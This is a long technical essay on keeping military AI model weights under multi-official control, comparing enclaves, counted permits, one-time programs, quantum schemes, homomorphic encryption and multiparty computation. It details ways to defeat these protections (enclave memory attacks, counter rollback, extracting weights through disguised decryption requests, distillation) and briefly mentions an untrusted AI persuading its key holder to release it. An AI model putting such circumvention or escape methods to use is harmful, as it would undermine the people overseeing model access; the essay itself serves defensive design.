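Intel and AMD both published advisories. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that both companies said attacks requiring physical access fall outside what their products are meant to prevent. Intel has indicated that an update can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors. NVIDIA's 2023 goals excluded "sophisticated physical attacks" but included resisting devices that tap the connection to a server's memory.

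Most responses since then have concerned the hardware's location and don't fix the encryption itself. Some enclave users now check that a machine is in a known cloud data center, or accept only particular processors they know are in a safe place. Intel has also published a method for site operators to sign a statement that they control a given processor. If a processor's keys leak, its owner can reset its identity, which invalidates the old statements. Tools for this method hadn't shipped by about mid-2026, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

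### Who has the machines

An attestation shows what code a chip is running, but not whose building the chip is in. This may not matter much for a bank that rents servers from Google. Google's data centers have armed guards, biometric checks and several layers of access control, and Google has little reason to attack its own customer. An intruder would have to smuggle in equipment and work on a live server unnoticed.

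A quorum lock is meant to restrain the people who control the guards. If the army owns the data center, a general can order a technician to open a server, and the army can sign whatever statements it likes about the server's location. Forethought's proposed international project would have a similar problem with the United States. A list of approved processors would exclude other machines but wouldn't stop the owner from tampering with the approved ones.

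Forged attestations are useful only if the officials then approve an unlock. If soldiers storm the building, the officials will know and can refuse. A secret attack months in advance is more dangerous, because the next routine unlock would deliver the data key. The servers therefore don't have to be impossible to open, as long as the officials can tell whether anyone has opened them.

The officials could keep the central model's servers in a separate building, with guards and cameras controlled by several institutions, and put seals on every machine. Inspectors could check the seals before each unlock. If a seal were broken, the officials would replace the processor and remove its identity from the approved list. This would be practical for a few servers that rarely restart. The protection would then depend on both the hardware and the inspectors, whom a faction might bribe or threaten.

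Using more sites doesn't help keep the weights secret. Several independent operators can compare results and catch one that alters the model's output, but each operator adds another machine from which the weights could leak. The 1,000 drones are an extreme case, since they spend much of their time in army depots and any of them may end up in enemy hands.

### Disguised weights on field devices

Small devices often have an enclave in the main processor but not in the chip that runs the AI model. Running the whole model inside the enclave would be slow. Designs such as Amulet and MirageNet instead give the unprotected chip a disguised version of the weights, while the enclave keeps the secret needed to use it.

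Suppose a model has two weights, 3 and 5. For inputs of 2 and 4, it calculates 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. The enclave chooses two secret factors, 4 and 2, and multiplies the weights by them, so the chip stores 12 and 10. The enclave divides every new set of inputs by the same factors, so in this case it sends the chip 0.5 and 2. The chip then calculates 12 × 0.5 + 10 × 2 = 26. A thief who copies the stored weights but uses the original inputs gets 12 × 2 + 10 × 4 = 64.

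A real model has many layers, with steps between them that aren't simple multiplication. The enclave can perform those steps itself, but then data has to pass back and forth at every layer. Or the designer can choose a disguise that still works after those steps, so that the enclave handles only the first input and the final output. This is faster, but fewer disguises work this way.

The disguise also has to withstand comparison with other models. If the developer built the on-board model by fine-tuning a public one, most of its weights will still be close to the public values. In the small example, a thief who knew the original weights were about 3 and 5 could divide 12 and 10 by them to get factors close to 4 and 2. Reordering the weights hides more, but it leaves their values unchanged, so a thief might still match them to the public ones. Practical designs need stronger disguises than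 these. As with the shuffled pictures, a thief could also try fine-tuning the disguised model to accept ordinary inputs.

If the disguise holds, a thief can't run the copied weights on other hardware, and a different secret in each drone keeps one captured enclave from exposing the rest. The drone still works for whoever has it, because its enclave will disguise any image from its camera. A faction that already controls 1,000 drones can therefore keep using them, though it can't make new drones with the same model.

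### Decrypting inside the AI chip

Another approach keeps the weights encrypted in the device's memory and decrypts each block only when it reaches the AI chip. The chip discards the readable version immediately after using it. Naskar's proposed design, Tessera, works this way. It is meant to prevent the kind of copying that Naskar demonstrated on Nvidia's small computer, because an administrator who read the memory would find only encrypted data.

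The chip must decrypt weights as fast as the model reads them. If the 16 GB on-board model reads all its weights ten times a second, that is 160 GB per second. Asad and Grunseid found that one core of a server processor can encrypt at most about 14 GB per second, so decryption at a similar speed would take around twelve cores. A drone would need a dedicated circuit instead. Compressing the weights to 4 bits would cut the required rate to 40 GB per second.

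The RTX PRO 6000 already does part of this by encrypting its traffic to external memory. However, that card is made for servers, and Tessera has not been tested as a complete chip. Encrypting memory also doesn't guarantee secrecy. The processors studied in TEE.fail encrypted theirs, but the same data in the same location always produced the same encrypted result, and the researchers could learn from the repetitions.

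The chip also needs the data key. Before a mission, the officials could approve a list of chips and send each one the encrypted key, as they would for an enclave in a data center. A drone must carry that key to restart in the field, so the chip must resist physical attack. An enemy could spend several months taking apart a captured drone in a laboratory, and the army could do the same with one from its own depot.

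## Keys that must be issued for every use

An enclave can keep the weights secret, but once five officials have approved a start, whoever controls the building can keep using the model. Requiring a new approval for every use would limit this. However, "per-use key" can mean three different arrangements, and one of them does not prevent a second use.

| Arrangement | What the officials release | What the user could keep | What stops a second use |
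|---|---|---|---|
| Session key: a new data key for the same weights each session | The data key, and with it the readable weights | The weights | Nothing |
| Counted permit: an approval that an enclave checks before each run | The data key, to the enclave only, and a signed permit | The outputs | A counter that the enclave relies on |
| One-time program: a scrambled model that works on one input | The scrambled model and some hardware tokens | One output and a used-up program | Each token gives out only one of its two keys |

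One-time programs come from a paper by three cryptographers, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's *One-Time Programs* (2008).

### Why session keys can make matters worse

On an ordinary server, issuing a new key for each session doesn't change what an administrator can copy, because the weights themselves stay the same. It also adds a step in which the weights are readable, since some machine has to decrypt the file and encrypt it again under the next key.

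Suppose each unlock carries a chance p that someone takes a copy, independently of all the others. The chance that n unlocks all pass without a copy is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one copy is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1 percent:

| Unlocks | Chance of at least one copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

The calculation for 1,000 unlocks is the same as for the 1,000 drones. To keep the total below 1 percent, the officials would need p to be about one in 100,000.

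Unlocks are often not independent, because they share a cause of failure, such as the same few administrators. Suppose the only risk is a 0.1 percent chance that the chief administrator was disloyal from the start. A disloyal administrator would copy the weights at the first unlock, so the other 999 unlocks would add no risk, and the total would stay at 0.1 percent instead of rising to 63 percent.

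The risk also varies over time, because a faction copies the weights when it is preparing to act. If 999 unlocks in calm times each carry a one in 10,000 risk of a leak, their combined risk is 9.5 percent. One more unlock during a crisis, with a risk of 50 percent, raises the total to 55 percent. The officials can't measure p either, since a successful thief has no reason to report the theft. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting leaks.

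Issuing a key for every use controls the unlock, but the danger may come in the hours that follow. Shutting the model down between sessions helps against a slow thief. Over a 10-megabit-per-second link, a thief gets only 4.5 GB of the central model in a one-hour session. But the weights stay the same between sessions, so the thief can continue from there and finish after 178 sessions. A thief can copy the 32-byte data key in a moment, and each new session offers another chance to do so.

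### Permits that an enclave counts

If an enclave works as intended, nobody outside it can copy the weights, and limits on use become meaningful. A counted permit for the central model could work like this:

1. The enclave proves which code it is running and sends the officials its public key, as it would for any unlock.
2. The officials write a permit that names the model, the enclave's public key, a serial number and a maximum number of outputs. Five of them sign it.
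3. The enclave checks the signatures and confirms that it hasn't seen the serial number before.
4. For each output, the enclave first adds one to its counter and then runs the model. At the maximum, it stops.

The enclave counts each use before releasing the output. Otherwise, the machine's owner could read each output and cut the power before the counter changed. Naming the public key in the permit prevents the owner from using the same permit in two enclaves.

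Restarts are harder to handle because an enclave loses its memory when the power goes off, so it has to save the count somewhere else, usually on a disk that the owner controls. Suppose a permit allows 300 outputs. The owner copies the disk when the count is 10, uses the remaining 290 outputs, switches the machine off and restores the copy. The enclave then reads a count of 10 and allows another 290. Encrypting the record doesn't prevent this, because the old record is genuine.

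The usual defense is a hardware counter that can only go up. The enclave writes the counter's current value into every record it saves and rejects any record with an older value. Goldwasser and colleagues (2008) cite a 2006 MIT technical report by Sarmenta, van Dijk and others on building such counters with a TPM, a small security chip found in many computers.

For the central model, the officials could avoid the problem by making every permit void after a restart. At the failure rate assumed earlier, a group of ten chips crashes about once every seven months, so the officials would rarely need to give an extra approval. This rule would not suit drones, which switch off after every flight.

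Expiry dates need a clock, and an enclave often gets the time from the surrounding machine, whose owner can set the clock back. A limit on the number of uses avoids this problem. Goldwasser and colleagues list needing neither a trusted clock nor a network connection as an advantage of their programs. But a permit that limits only the number of outputs never expires, so a faction could use the remaining outputs a year later. The officials could prevent this by requiring the enclave to get a new signed message from them after every 50 outputs. Each message would have to include a random number that the enclave had just chosen, so that the owner couldn't replay an old message. If the officials stopped replying, a faction would get at most 50 more outputs.

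### Keeping the keys offline

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest an offline key service that can be connected manually or automatically when someone needs to decrypt the weights. Connecting it manually is safer, because an attacker who can fake a request could also trigger an automatic connection.

This protection weakens as approvals become more frequent. If each request keeps the service online for ten minutes, one daily request exposes it for 0.7 percent of the day, and a hundred expose it for 69 percent.

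The officials can reduce this conflict by using two sets of keys. They need the shares that decrypt the data key only when an enclave starts, so they can keep those shares in safes most of the time. They can sign permits with separate keys on devices they carry every day. A thief who stole five of those devices could extend the use of a running enclave but couldn't decrypt the weights.

The counter is part of the approved program, so it limits only people who have to use that program. An army that extracts the data key from the hardware, or tricks the officials with a forged attestation, can run the model in software that has no counter.

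### One mission, approved in three ways

Suppose the central model runs for a week at a time, and staff use it for 20 missions in that week. Each mission takes 300 outputs, where an output is a complete order or report, not a single word. Gathering five approvals takes ten minutes, and each official who approves spends two minutes reading the request. The seven officials share the work equally.

| One approval covers | Approvals a week | Delay per mission | Reading per official each week | What one bad approval allows |
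|---|---|---|---|---|
| A session of one week | 1 | None once the session has begun | 1.4 minutes | 20 missions, or 6,000 outputs |
| One mission | 20 | 10 minutes | 29 minutes | 300 outputs |
| One output | 6,000 | 50 hours | 143 hours | 1 output |

The 50-hour delay is calculated on the assumption that each output depends on the one before, so the approvals can't overlap. Even if the approvals could overlap, each official would spend 143 of the week's 168 hours reading. Approving every output is feasible only for a model that produces very few, such as one campaign plan a day.

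Approval per session adds little burden but gives a faction up to a week of use without further approval. Approval per mission is a reasonable compromise, although the number of outputs is a poor measure of harm, since one order could send all 1,000 drones into a city. A mission permit should therefore also limit the area, the number of machines and the kinds of action.

The officials could also approve each mission and then decide separately on any order to use weapons. If 3 of the 300 outputs are such orders, there are 80 approvals a week, which take each official just under two hours to read. Each mission waits 40 minutes, which is tolerable for a planned strike but slow for a battle. The enclave has to recognize which outputs order an attack, and a user might get the model to describe an attack in harmless words. A fixed output format would help if only one field could release weapons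 and the drones ignored everything outside that field.

Drones create a harder problem because an enemy may jam their radio links. The officials would have to load permits in advance, and a faction that took over the drones would get all the unused permits. If each of 1,000 drones held permits for ten flights, the faction would get 10,000 flights. Loading one flight at a time would cut this to 1,000, but it would also ground the drones whenever the officials couldn't be reached.

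### Programs that run only once

Counted permits depend on complicated hardware that runs the entire model. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted to enforce single use with much simpler hardware.

Software can't do this alone, because the user can copy a program before running it and then run the copy on another input. Even if the program deletes itself after running, the copy remains. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore add small hardware tokens, each of which stores two secret keys and one tamper-proof bit. When the user requests one of the keys, the token checks that the bit is 0, changes it to 1 and returns the key. It rejects all later requests. The token never accesses the other key, so an attacker who measures its power use or radio emissions learns nothing about that key.

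The vendor scrambles the program with a method called garbling, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao invented in the 1980s. For example, a program might have a single logic gate, AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The vendor picks two random keys for each input, one for 0 and one for 1, and does the same for the output. The vendor publishes a table with four rows, one for each combination of inputs. Each row contains the correct output key, encrypted with the two matching input keys.

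A user who wants to calculate 1 AND 0 gets the 1 key from the first token and the 0 key from the second. These keys open exactly one row, which contains the output key for 0. To try 1 AND 1, the user would need the second token's 1 key, which they can no longer get. Larger programs chain many gates, using one gate's output keys as input keys for the next, and need one token for each bit of input.

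A user could also study the first few keys before choosing the remaining input bits, and the standard security proof for garbling doesn't cover this case. Goldwasser and colleagues fix this by hiding a random bit in each token. Together, these bits mask the result, so the user learns nothing about it until they have used all the tokens.

The problem for AI is the size of the scrambled program, which grows with the number of steps in the calculation because each gate works only once. To produce one text token (a word fragment), the central model performs about 400 billion multiplications, each followed by an addition. If each pair takes 500 gates and each gate takes 32 bytes, the program for one text token would take up 6,400 TB, which is 8,000 times the size of the model. Sending it at 10 gigabits per second would take 59 days. A single pass of the on-board model would need 128 TB. These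 figures are rough, but even a hundredfold improvement would leave the method useless for a model this large.

In 2008, Goldwasser and colleagues considered an alternative that would keep the program about as small as the original by using a shielded processor with a built-in key and a counter. They thought such processors were too complex and expensive, and warned that one leaked key would break the whole scheme. Today's enclaves resemble that design and have become affordable, but the warning about leaked keys still holds.

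Even the simple hardware tokens that these schemes require do "not actually exist" as a product, according to *One-Time Programs* (2022), a blog post with the same title as the original paper. The post describes an attempt to build one-time programs from hardware already in phones and cloud services.

### Can quantum physics replace the token?

Nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, and measuring one usually changes it. This suggests storing a program in a quantum state that the user destroys by running the program.

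The idea fails for programs that always give the same output for the same input. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that a measurement disturbs a state only if the result was uncertain. If the program's output was certain, the user can read it, run the calculation backwards to restore the original state, and start again with a new input. Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila proved this limit in 2013. It rules out this kind of protection for an on-board model that always gives the same label to the same picture.

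Programs with random outputs are more promising, and many language models generate text partly at random. Gunn and Movassagh (2024), in *Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm*, propose a scheme that they say covers generative AI. The user gets a small quantum state and an ordinary digital program, scrambled so that nobody can see how it works. Measuring the state produces a valid code for one input of the user's choice, and the user can't produce a second code. The program checks the code, calculates its random numbers from the input and the code, and gives an answer.

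The quantum part is small and doesn't depend on the model's size, so the 800 GB can stay in ordinary storage. Scrambling the program, known as obfuscation, is the difficult part. In their proof, Gunn and Movassagh treat the scrambled program as a perfect black box, which real code can only approximate. Nobody appears to have obfuscated a program close to the size of the central model.

The outputs also have to be very unpredictable. If the most likely output has a probability of 1 in 2^τ, Gunn and Movassagh's central result limits an attacker's advantage after q queries to roughly q³/2^τ. For a million queries, q³ is about 2⁶⁰, so the limit is about one in a trillion when τ = 100 but guarantees nothing when τ = 60. A long written answer might be unpredictable enough, but a choice among ten targets has a τ of at most 3.3.

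Gupte, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On Best-Possible One-Time Programs*, note that if part of a program's output is always the same for a given input, an attacker can extract that part for many inputs. If the central model always chose the same target in a given situation, a user could probably find out its choice in one situation after another, even if the model worded its plan differently each time. The paper also shows, under a standard assumption about hard problems, that no general method can give every program the best one-time protection possible for it.

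*Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (Liu, Raizes and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest match to a counted permit and mentions access to a powerful AI model as a possible use. Its programs have a memory and can enforce a budget of k uses. The user can neither restore an earlier state nor split the program into two branches, the two tricks that enclaves need special counters and permits to prevent. The quantum token barely grows as k increases. But the proof again assumes a perfect black box, and Liu and colleagues leave a version without that assumption to future work.

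Another line of research still relies on some trusted hardware. *Quantum One-Time Memories from Stateless Hardware* (2025) combines quantum states with devices that keep no record of earlier use. This would remove the need for a tamper-proof counter, as long as the attacker can't send quantum queries to the device. *Towards Simple and Useful One-Time Programs in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (2026) instead assumes that the attacker's quantum computer can run only a limited number of steps at a time. It notes that users would want to store such programs in quantum memory until they need them, which some earlier schemes rule out.

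### Copy protection

Quantum copy protection allows unlimited runs but no second working copy. In *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection*, Aaronson, Liu and colleagues (2020) split each answer into two parts. One black box returns a random mask, and the other returns the answer combined with that mask. Each box requires a different use of the same quantum state. One person can use the state for the first box, restore it and use it for the second. If two people try to share the state, at least one of them can't get both parts.

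They proved that this works for any program that a user can't learn from its inputs and outputs, again assuming perfect black boxes. Ananth and La Placa showed that, under certain assumptions, no method can protect every such program when it runs as real code. *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (2026) reports that researchers haven't agreed on the best definition of copy protection even for decryption keys, which are far simpler than AI models. *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (2026) removes one assumption from existing results for some families of programs, but those results still rely on a quantum form of obfuscation.

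Even perfect copy protection would do little to help the officials. It would stop a foreign thief from duplicating the model, but a faction that seized the data center would have the one working copy and could run it as often as it liked.

### Certified deletion

Certified deletion would let the holder of an encrypted file prove that it is gone, which is impossible with ordinary data. In Broadbent and Islam's *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019), the sender stores random bits in qubits, the basic units of quantum information. A qubit can store a bit in two ways, and reading it the wrong way gives a random result and destroys the bit. The sender secretly chooses one of the two ways for each qubit and masks the message with the bits stored in the first way.

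To delete the message, the recipient reads every qubit in the second way. This destroys the masking bits but gives correct results for all the others, which the sender can check. From then on, the recipient can't read the message even with the key. The equipment only has to prepare and measure single qubits.

The proof requires that the recipient not have the key before producing the certificate. Broadbent and Islam note that someone with the key and the encrypted message could read the message without disturbing it, then produce a convincing proof of deletion. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion* (2026) lists as impossible the opposite guarantee, that decrypting a file would prevent a later certificate.

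The certificate is therefore useless after an unlock, when the officials would most want it. It could show that a backup site had destroyed an encrypted copy that nobody had opened. *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022) describes a way for a server to work on data it can't read and then prove that it has deleted the data, but this requires homomorphic encryption.

Broadbent and Islam's scheme needs at least one qubit for every bit of the message, so the central model would need at least 6.4 trillion qubits. In 2025, physicists at Caltech held 6,100 atoms as qubits, a record at the time, and the atoms kept their quantum states for about 13 seconds. The model would need about a billion times as many qubits, and they would have to keep their states for as long as the backup had to last.

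The officials could protect only the 256-bit data key this way and leave the weights under ordinary encryption. *Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model* (2026) describes a scheme that uses a group of qubits to mask each bit. With groups of 128, the data key would need 32,768 qubits, about five times the Caltech record. More efficient schemes may need fewer, so the number of qubits is a much smaller obstacle here than keeping them stable for months.

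### Learning the model from its outputs

Copy protection can't work for a program that someone can learn from its inputs and outputs, because an attacker can query the protected version, rebuild the program and copy the result. Distillation, in which AI developers train a new model on another model's outputs, is similar. The new model gains some of the old one's abilities without anyone needing to see the original weights.

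In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens in millions of requests from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies write that this gave the companies "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and lower costs.

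Some details in the warning are inconsistent. According to the warning, DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in early 2025, and neither of those US models was available until August 2025 or later. The US companies had made similar accusations in February 2026, which supports the overall account. According to Lawfare, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini.

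The quality of the resulting models is less clear. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers an April 2026 memo by White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, in whose view the copies appear to match US models at a fraction of the cost. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) adds that, according to the memo, the copies don't reproduce the originals' full capabilities. Both claims can be true if the copies do well on common tests but worse elsewhere.

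Limits on each account do little against distillation. Anthropic's figures come to about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could easily reach. The agencies describe companies that spread requests over many providers, share subscriptions and switch automatically to another route when one is blocked. A lower limit would mostly force them to open more accounts.

A limit on total use works much better, and an armed force can set one because it has few users. At 6,000 outputs a week, the central model would take 51 years to produce 16 million, but only about four months to produce 100,000, which might be enough to copy a narrow skill. The officials could slow copying further by having the enclave release only the final order, without the reasoning behind it, since the agencies list extracting reasoning among the more advanced methods.

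The agencies also advise companies to subtly change their answers to suspected distillers. This is too risky for an army, because its own commanders could receive slightly worse answers.

Limits on use offer almost no protection for the on-board model. A drone that analyzes thirty pictures a second produces 108,000 labeled pictures in an hour, more than the number of queries in the attack Google described. The army may store those labels to check how the drones performed. A faction could use the records from a few approved flights to train its own model, which would need no permit.

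## Running a model that nobody can read whole

Enclaves and counted permits keep the readable weights inside a chip, so the officials must trust that chip. Other methods try to avoid having a complete readable copy of the weights anywhere. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. Secure multiparty computation splits every number among several computers, and a 2026 design from Pluralis Research splits up the model's layers instead.

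### Unlocking the model or only its answers

In 2009, the cryptographer Craig Gentry published the first plausible way to run any calculation on encrypted data. A year later, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed using it to contain a powerful AI that nobody trusts. The AI would run in encrypted form, isolated from the secret key, so its calculations would be unreadable from outside. An encrypted test would check the AI's answer, and the key holder would decrypt the test's one-bit result, pass or fail, before decrypting anything else.

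In 2017, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Trask trained a small neural network that stayed encrypted throughout its training. He pointed out that the key holder could decrypt either the network itself or individual predictions, and thought the second seemed safer.

Christiano and Trask both wanted to protect people from an AI, and critics objected that a very capable AI might persuade the key holder to release it. A quorum lock instead protects the model from the people who run it, but Trask's choice between decrypting the weights and decrypting only the outputs matters just as much. If five officials decrypt the weights, the server's operator can copy them, as after any ordinary unlock. If the officials decrypt only an output, the operator never has readable weights, and the next output needs five officials again. A faction that seized the data center could then run the model but couldn't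 read the orders it produced.

The officials wouldn't have to study all 6,000 outputs a week. Their devices could respond automatically within the limits of a mission permit, but they would then have to stay online. Unlike a counted permit, this limit doesn't rely on a counter in the army's own hardware.

### One layer under a shared key

The 2-of-3 lock from earlier hides the secret 9, and its shares are 2, 8 and 1, modulo 13. Suppose the lock protects a layer with weights 3 and 2. For inputs of 1 and 2, the layer should output 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7.

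1. **Encrypt the weights.** For each weight, the developer picks a random number a and stores the pair (a, 9a + weight). With a = 5, the weight 3 becomes (5, 48), or (5, 9) modulo 13. With a = 3, the weight 2 becomes (3, 29), or (3, 3).
2. **Calculate.** The server multiplies each pair by its input and adds the results. That gives (5 + 6, 9 + 6), or (11, 2) modulo 13, which is an encrypted 7.
3. **Decrypt partially.** Holder 1 multiplies 11 by the share 2 and gets 22, or 9. Holder 3 multiplies 11 by the share 1 and gets 11.
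4. **Combine.** With the usual multipliers, 8 and 6, the partial results give 8 × 9 + 6 × 11 = 138, or 8. Subtracting this from the 2 in the encrypted output gives −6, which is 7 modulo 13.

The server never held the weights or the secret in readable form, and the holders decrypted nothing but the output.

The toy version isn't secure. Anyone who knew one weight could solve for the secret, and each partial result reveals the holder's share. Real schemes prevent this by adding small random errors and working with long lists of much larger numbers. They also let the developer encrypt with a public key, without needing the secret. The server receives evaluation keys. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* explains that these keys permit operations such as multiplication but not decryption.

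The calculation gets much harder after the first layer. That layer's output is encrypted, so the second layer has to multiply encrypted weights by encrypted inputs. According to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026), multiplying two encrypted numbers takes substantially more computation than simpler operations. In *HE-OFT*, a system for joint fine-tuning, Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü (2026) found that one encrypted layer took 39 milliseconds with encrypted inputs and 5.4 milliseconds with readable ones.

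The encryption schemes used for language models can only add and multiply, so engineers replace the model's other functions with approximations. Each multiplication uses up part of a limited allowance. When the allowance runs out, the server has to refresh the encrypted numbers in a slow step called bootstrapping.

Encrypted weights also take up far more space. In one setting that Kanpak and colleagues used, an encrypted block holds 16,384 numbers in about 4 megabytes, or 256 bytes per number. At that rate, the on-board model would grow from 16 GB to about 2 TB, and the central model from 800 GB to about 100 TB.

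### What honest key holders can't check

The key that decrypts the outputs also decrypts the weights. Five officials could therefore conspire to read the whole model, and even five honest ones could help leak it by mistake. Kanpak and colleagues prove that key holders can't tell an encrypted output from an encrypted piece of the model. If a dishonest operator sends them a block of weights and calls it an answer, they will help decrypt it. In this system, the secret part of the smallest model fits in one block, so a single unchecked request could leak that entire part.

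A large model would leak much more slowly. At 16,384 weights per false request and 6,000 requests a week, the operator would need about 490,000 requests (19 months) to extract the on-board model and about 24 million (78 years) to extract the central one. Packing several compressed weights into each number could shorten both times, perhaps tenfold. Even so, a cap on decryptions protects the central model far better here than after an ordinary unlock, when the operator could copy it in minutes.

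Kanpak and colleagues suggest two stronger remedies, neither of which their system includes. An independent checker could repeat the server's calculation and compare the encrypted results bit for bit, but for the central model this would require a second data center controlled by someone else. Or the server could supply a mathematical proof that it ran the right calculation. More simply, the officials could combine their partial results on their own device and look at the output before passing it on, since a block of weights looks nothing like an order.

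A dishonest official could also change an output, such as the choice of a target, without being noticed. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* warns that a faulty partial decryption can corrupt a result without any error message. In the small example, if holder 3 sends 12 instead of 11, the output becomes 1 instead of 7. To guard against this, two different groups of five officials could decrypt each important order and compare the results.

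The random errors in partial decryptions also have to be large enough. Kanpak and colleagues acknowledge that their software adds much smaller errors than their security proof requires. By their estimate, a user working with the server's operator could recover the joint secret key by repeating one query about 500,000 times. In the officials' case, that would expose the weights as well. They recommend refusing repeated queries and adding larger errors, though still smaller than the proof assumes.

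### Splitting every weight into random shares

Secure multiparty computation gives each computer a random-looking share of every weight. Suppose a layer has the weights 3 and 5, its inputs are 2 and 4, and two computers keep only the last two digits of every number. The correct output is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26.

| | Share of the weight 3 | Share of the weight 5 | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
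| Computer A | 71 | 38 | 71 × 2 + 38 × 4 = 294 | 94 |
| Computer B | 32 | 67 | 32 × 2 + 67 × 4 = 332 | 32 |
| Sum | 103, or 3 | 105, or 5 | | 126, or 26 |

Computer A's shares are random, and each of computer B's shares is the original weight minus A's matching share. Neither computer's operator learns anything about the weights from one set of shares.

This calculation is almost as fast as the ordinary one, but it works only because both computers can read the inputs. After the first layer, the computers hold only shares of the values they have to multiply. They can still multiply them by using random numbers prepared in advance. To multiply 3 by 2 with both hidden, they might use 41, 17 and the last two digits of their product, 697, which are 97. Each computer holds only a share of each of these three numbers.

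The computers first reveal the differences 3 − 41 and 2 − 17, which wrap around to 62 and 85 because only two digits are kept. These reveal nothing about 3 or 2, because 41 and 17 were random. The product is 97 + 62 × 17 + 85 × 41 + 62 × 85 = 9,906, which becomes 6 when only the last two digits are kept. Each computer can work out its own share of that sum. The next multiplication needs fresh random numbers.

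Every exchange of this kind takes time. A typical model of the on-board model's size has 32 layers. If each layer took ten rounds of messages and each round took 50 milliseconds between distant institutions, the computers would spend 16 seconds waiting during each pass through the model. Aloufi and colleagues say these protocols typically require heavy communication and need all parties to take part throughout. Some versions, though, use points on a curve, as the shares of a key do, and can tolerate absent parties.

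Multiparty computation suits a quorum in one respect, because any institution whose share is essential can stop the model by switching off its computer. But the operators could secretly combine their shares to recover the weights. The computers would therefore have to be in separate buildings under separate command, since an army that owned all of them could combine the shares itself.

### How long an answer takes

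The fastest results for homomorphic encryption come from systems that hide a user's question from the company running the model, while the company keeps its weights in plaintext. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*, state that they don't protect the weights. You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, also worked with readable weights. A quorum lock built on either system would be slower because it would have to encrypt the weights too.

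For multiparty computation, *FESC* (2026) cites PUMA, an older system that ran a language model with 7 billion weights.

| System | Model and task | Hardware | Time | Are the weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | 8 billion weights, reading 128 tokens | Eight RTX PRO 6000 chips | 21.6 seconds | No |
| You and colleagues | Same | Eight H100 chips | 25.3 seconds | No |
| You and colleagues | Same | One H100 chip | 94.5 seconds | No |
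| Fan and colleagues | Same | One H100 chip | 366.4 seconds | No |
| PUMA | 7 billion weights, producing one token | Several servers | About 5 minutes | Yes |

You and colleagues also mention Sylph, a specialized system whose developers reported 20 seconds for the same model on several chips. All the homomorphic times cover only reading the input, and writing an answer takes further passes. *Cachemir* (2026) describes a system designed for writing the answer.

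Without encryption, one H100 can process 128 tokens in roughly a hundredth of a second. Encryption makes this about ten thousand times slower, while a well-configured enclave slows a model by only a few percent.

A drone that analyzes thirty pictures a second has 33 milliseconds for each. Even the 21.6-second result is about 650 times too slow for that, and a truck at 72 kilometers per hour would move 430 meters in that time. The drone would also have to carry eight server chips or depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam. Image models can be much smaller, but Kanpak and colleagues list 2.26 seconds per query for CryptPEFT, a two-party system for such a model. CryptPEFT also protects only small parts added to the model.

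Planning allows more time, but the central model is fifty times as large as the one in the table. If the time grew in proportion, one pass on eight chips would take 18 minutes. Writing a 200-token order could then take two and a half days, although a pass for a single token may take less time than one that reads a whole input.

These systems are improving quickly. On a single H100, the November 2026 system from You and colleagues was almost four times as fast as the September system from Fan and colleagues. A few more gains of that size could make encrypted planning practical with a small model. Encrypting the weights as well would lose some of that speed, and nobody appears to have published a timing for a language model of this size with its weights under a shared homomorphic key.

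### Who sees the weights first

Whoever encrypts or splits the weights starts with a readable copy. Usually this is the developer, and any readable copies left over from training would make the later protection pointless. Training under encryption would avoid the problem, but so far it works only for tiny models.

The closest example is POSEIDON, which keeps a model encrypted under a divided key from the start of training. According to Kanpak and colleagues, ten parties trained a small image network this way in 5,283 seconds (about an hour and a half). The projected time for fifty parties was 175 hours.

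Researchers have applied encrypted fine-tuning to language models, but again to protect something other than the original weights. In *Felid*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with only two layers, in batches of 16 examples, in 650 seconds, eight times as fast as the best earlier system. The client's data and the new adapter stay encrypted, but the server holds the original weights in readable form. The server in *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) also holds readable weights.

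The officials could take the client's place in such a system and share its key among themselves. The adapter would then never exist in readable form, so the server's operator could copy the old model but not the update. This might be worthwhile for the on-board model one day, since an update that recognizes new decoys can be more valuable than the underlying model, but there is still a large gap between a model with two layers and one with 32.

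Kanpak and colleagues' HE-OFT system comes closest to a quorum lock. It lets several organizations build a classifier together without giving anyone the result:

1. Each organization fine-tunes an adapter and a final layer on its own data, in plaintext, starting from the same public model.
2. It keeps the adapter and uploads only the change to the final layer, encrypted under a joint key.
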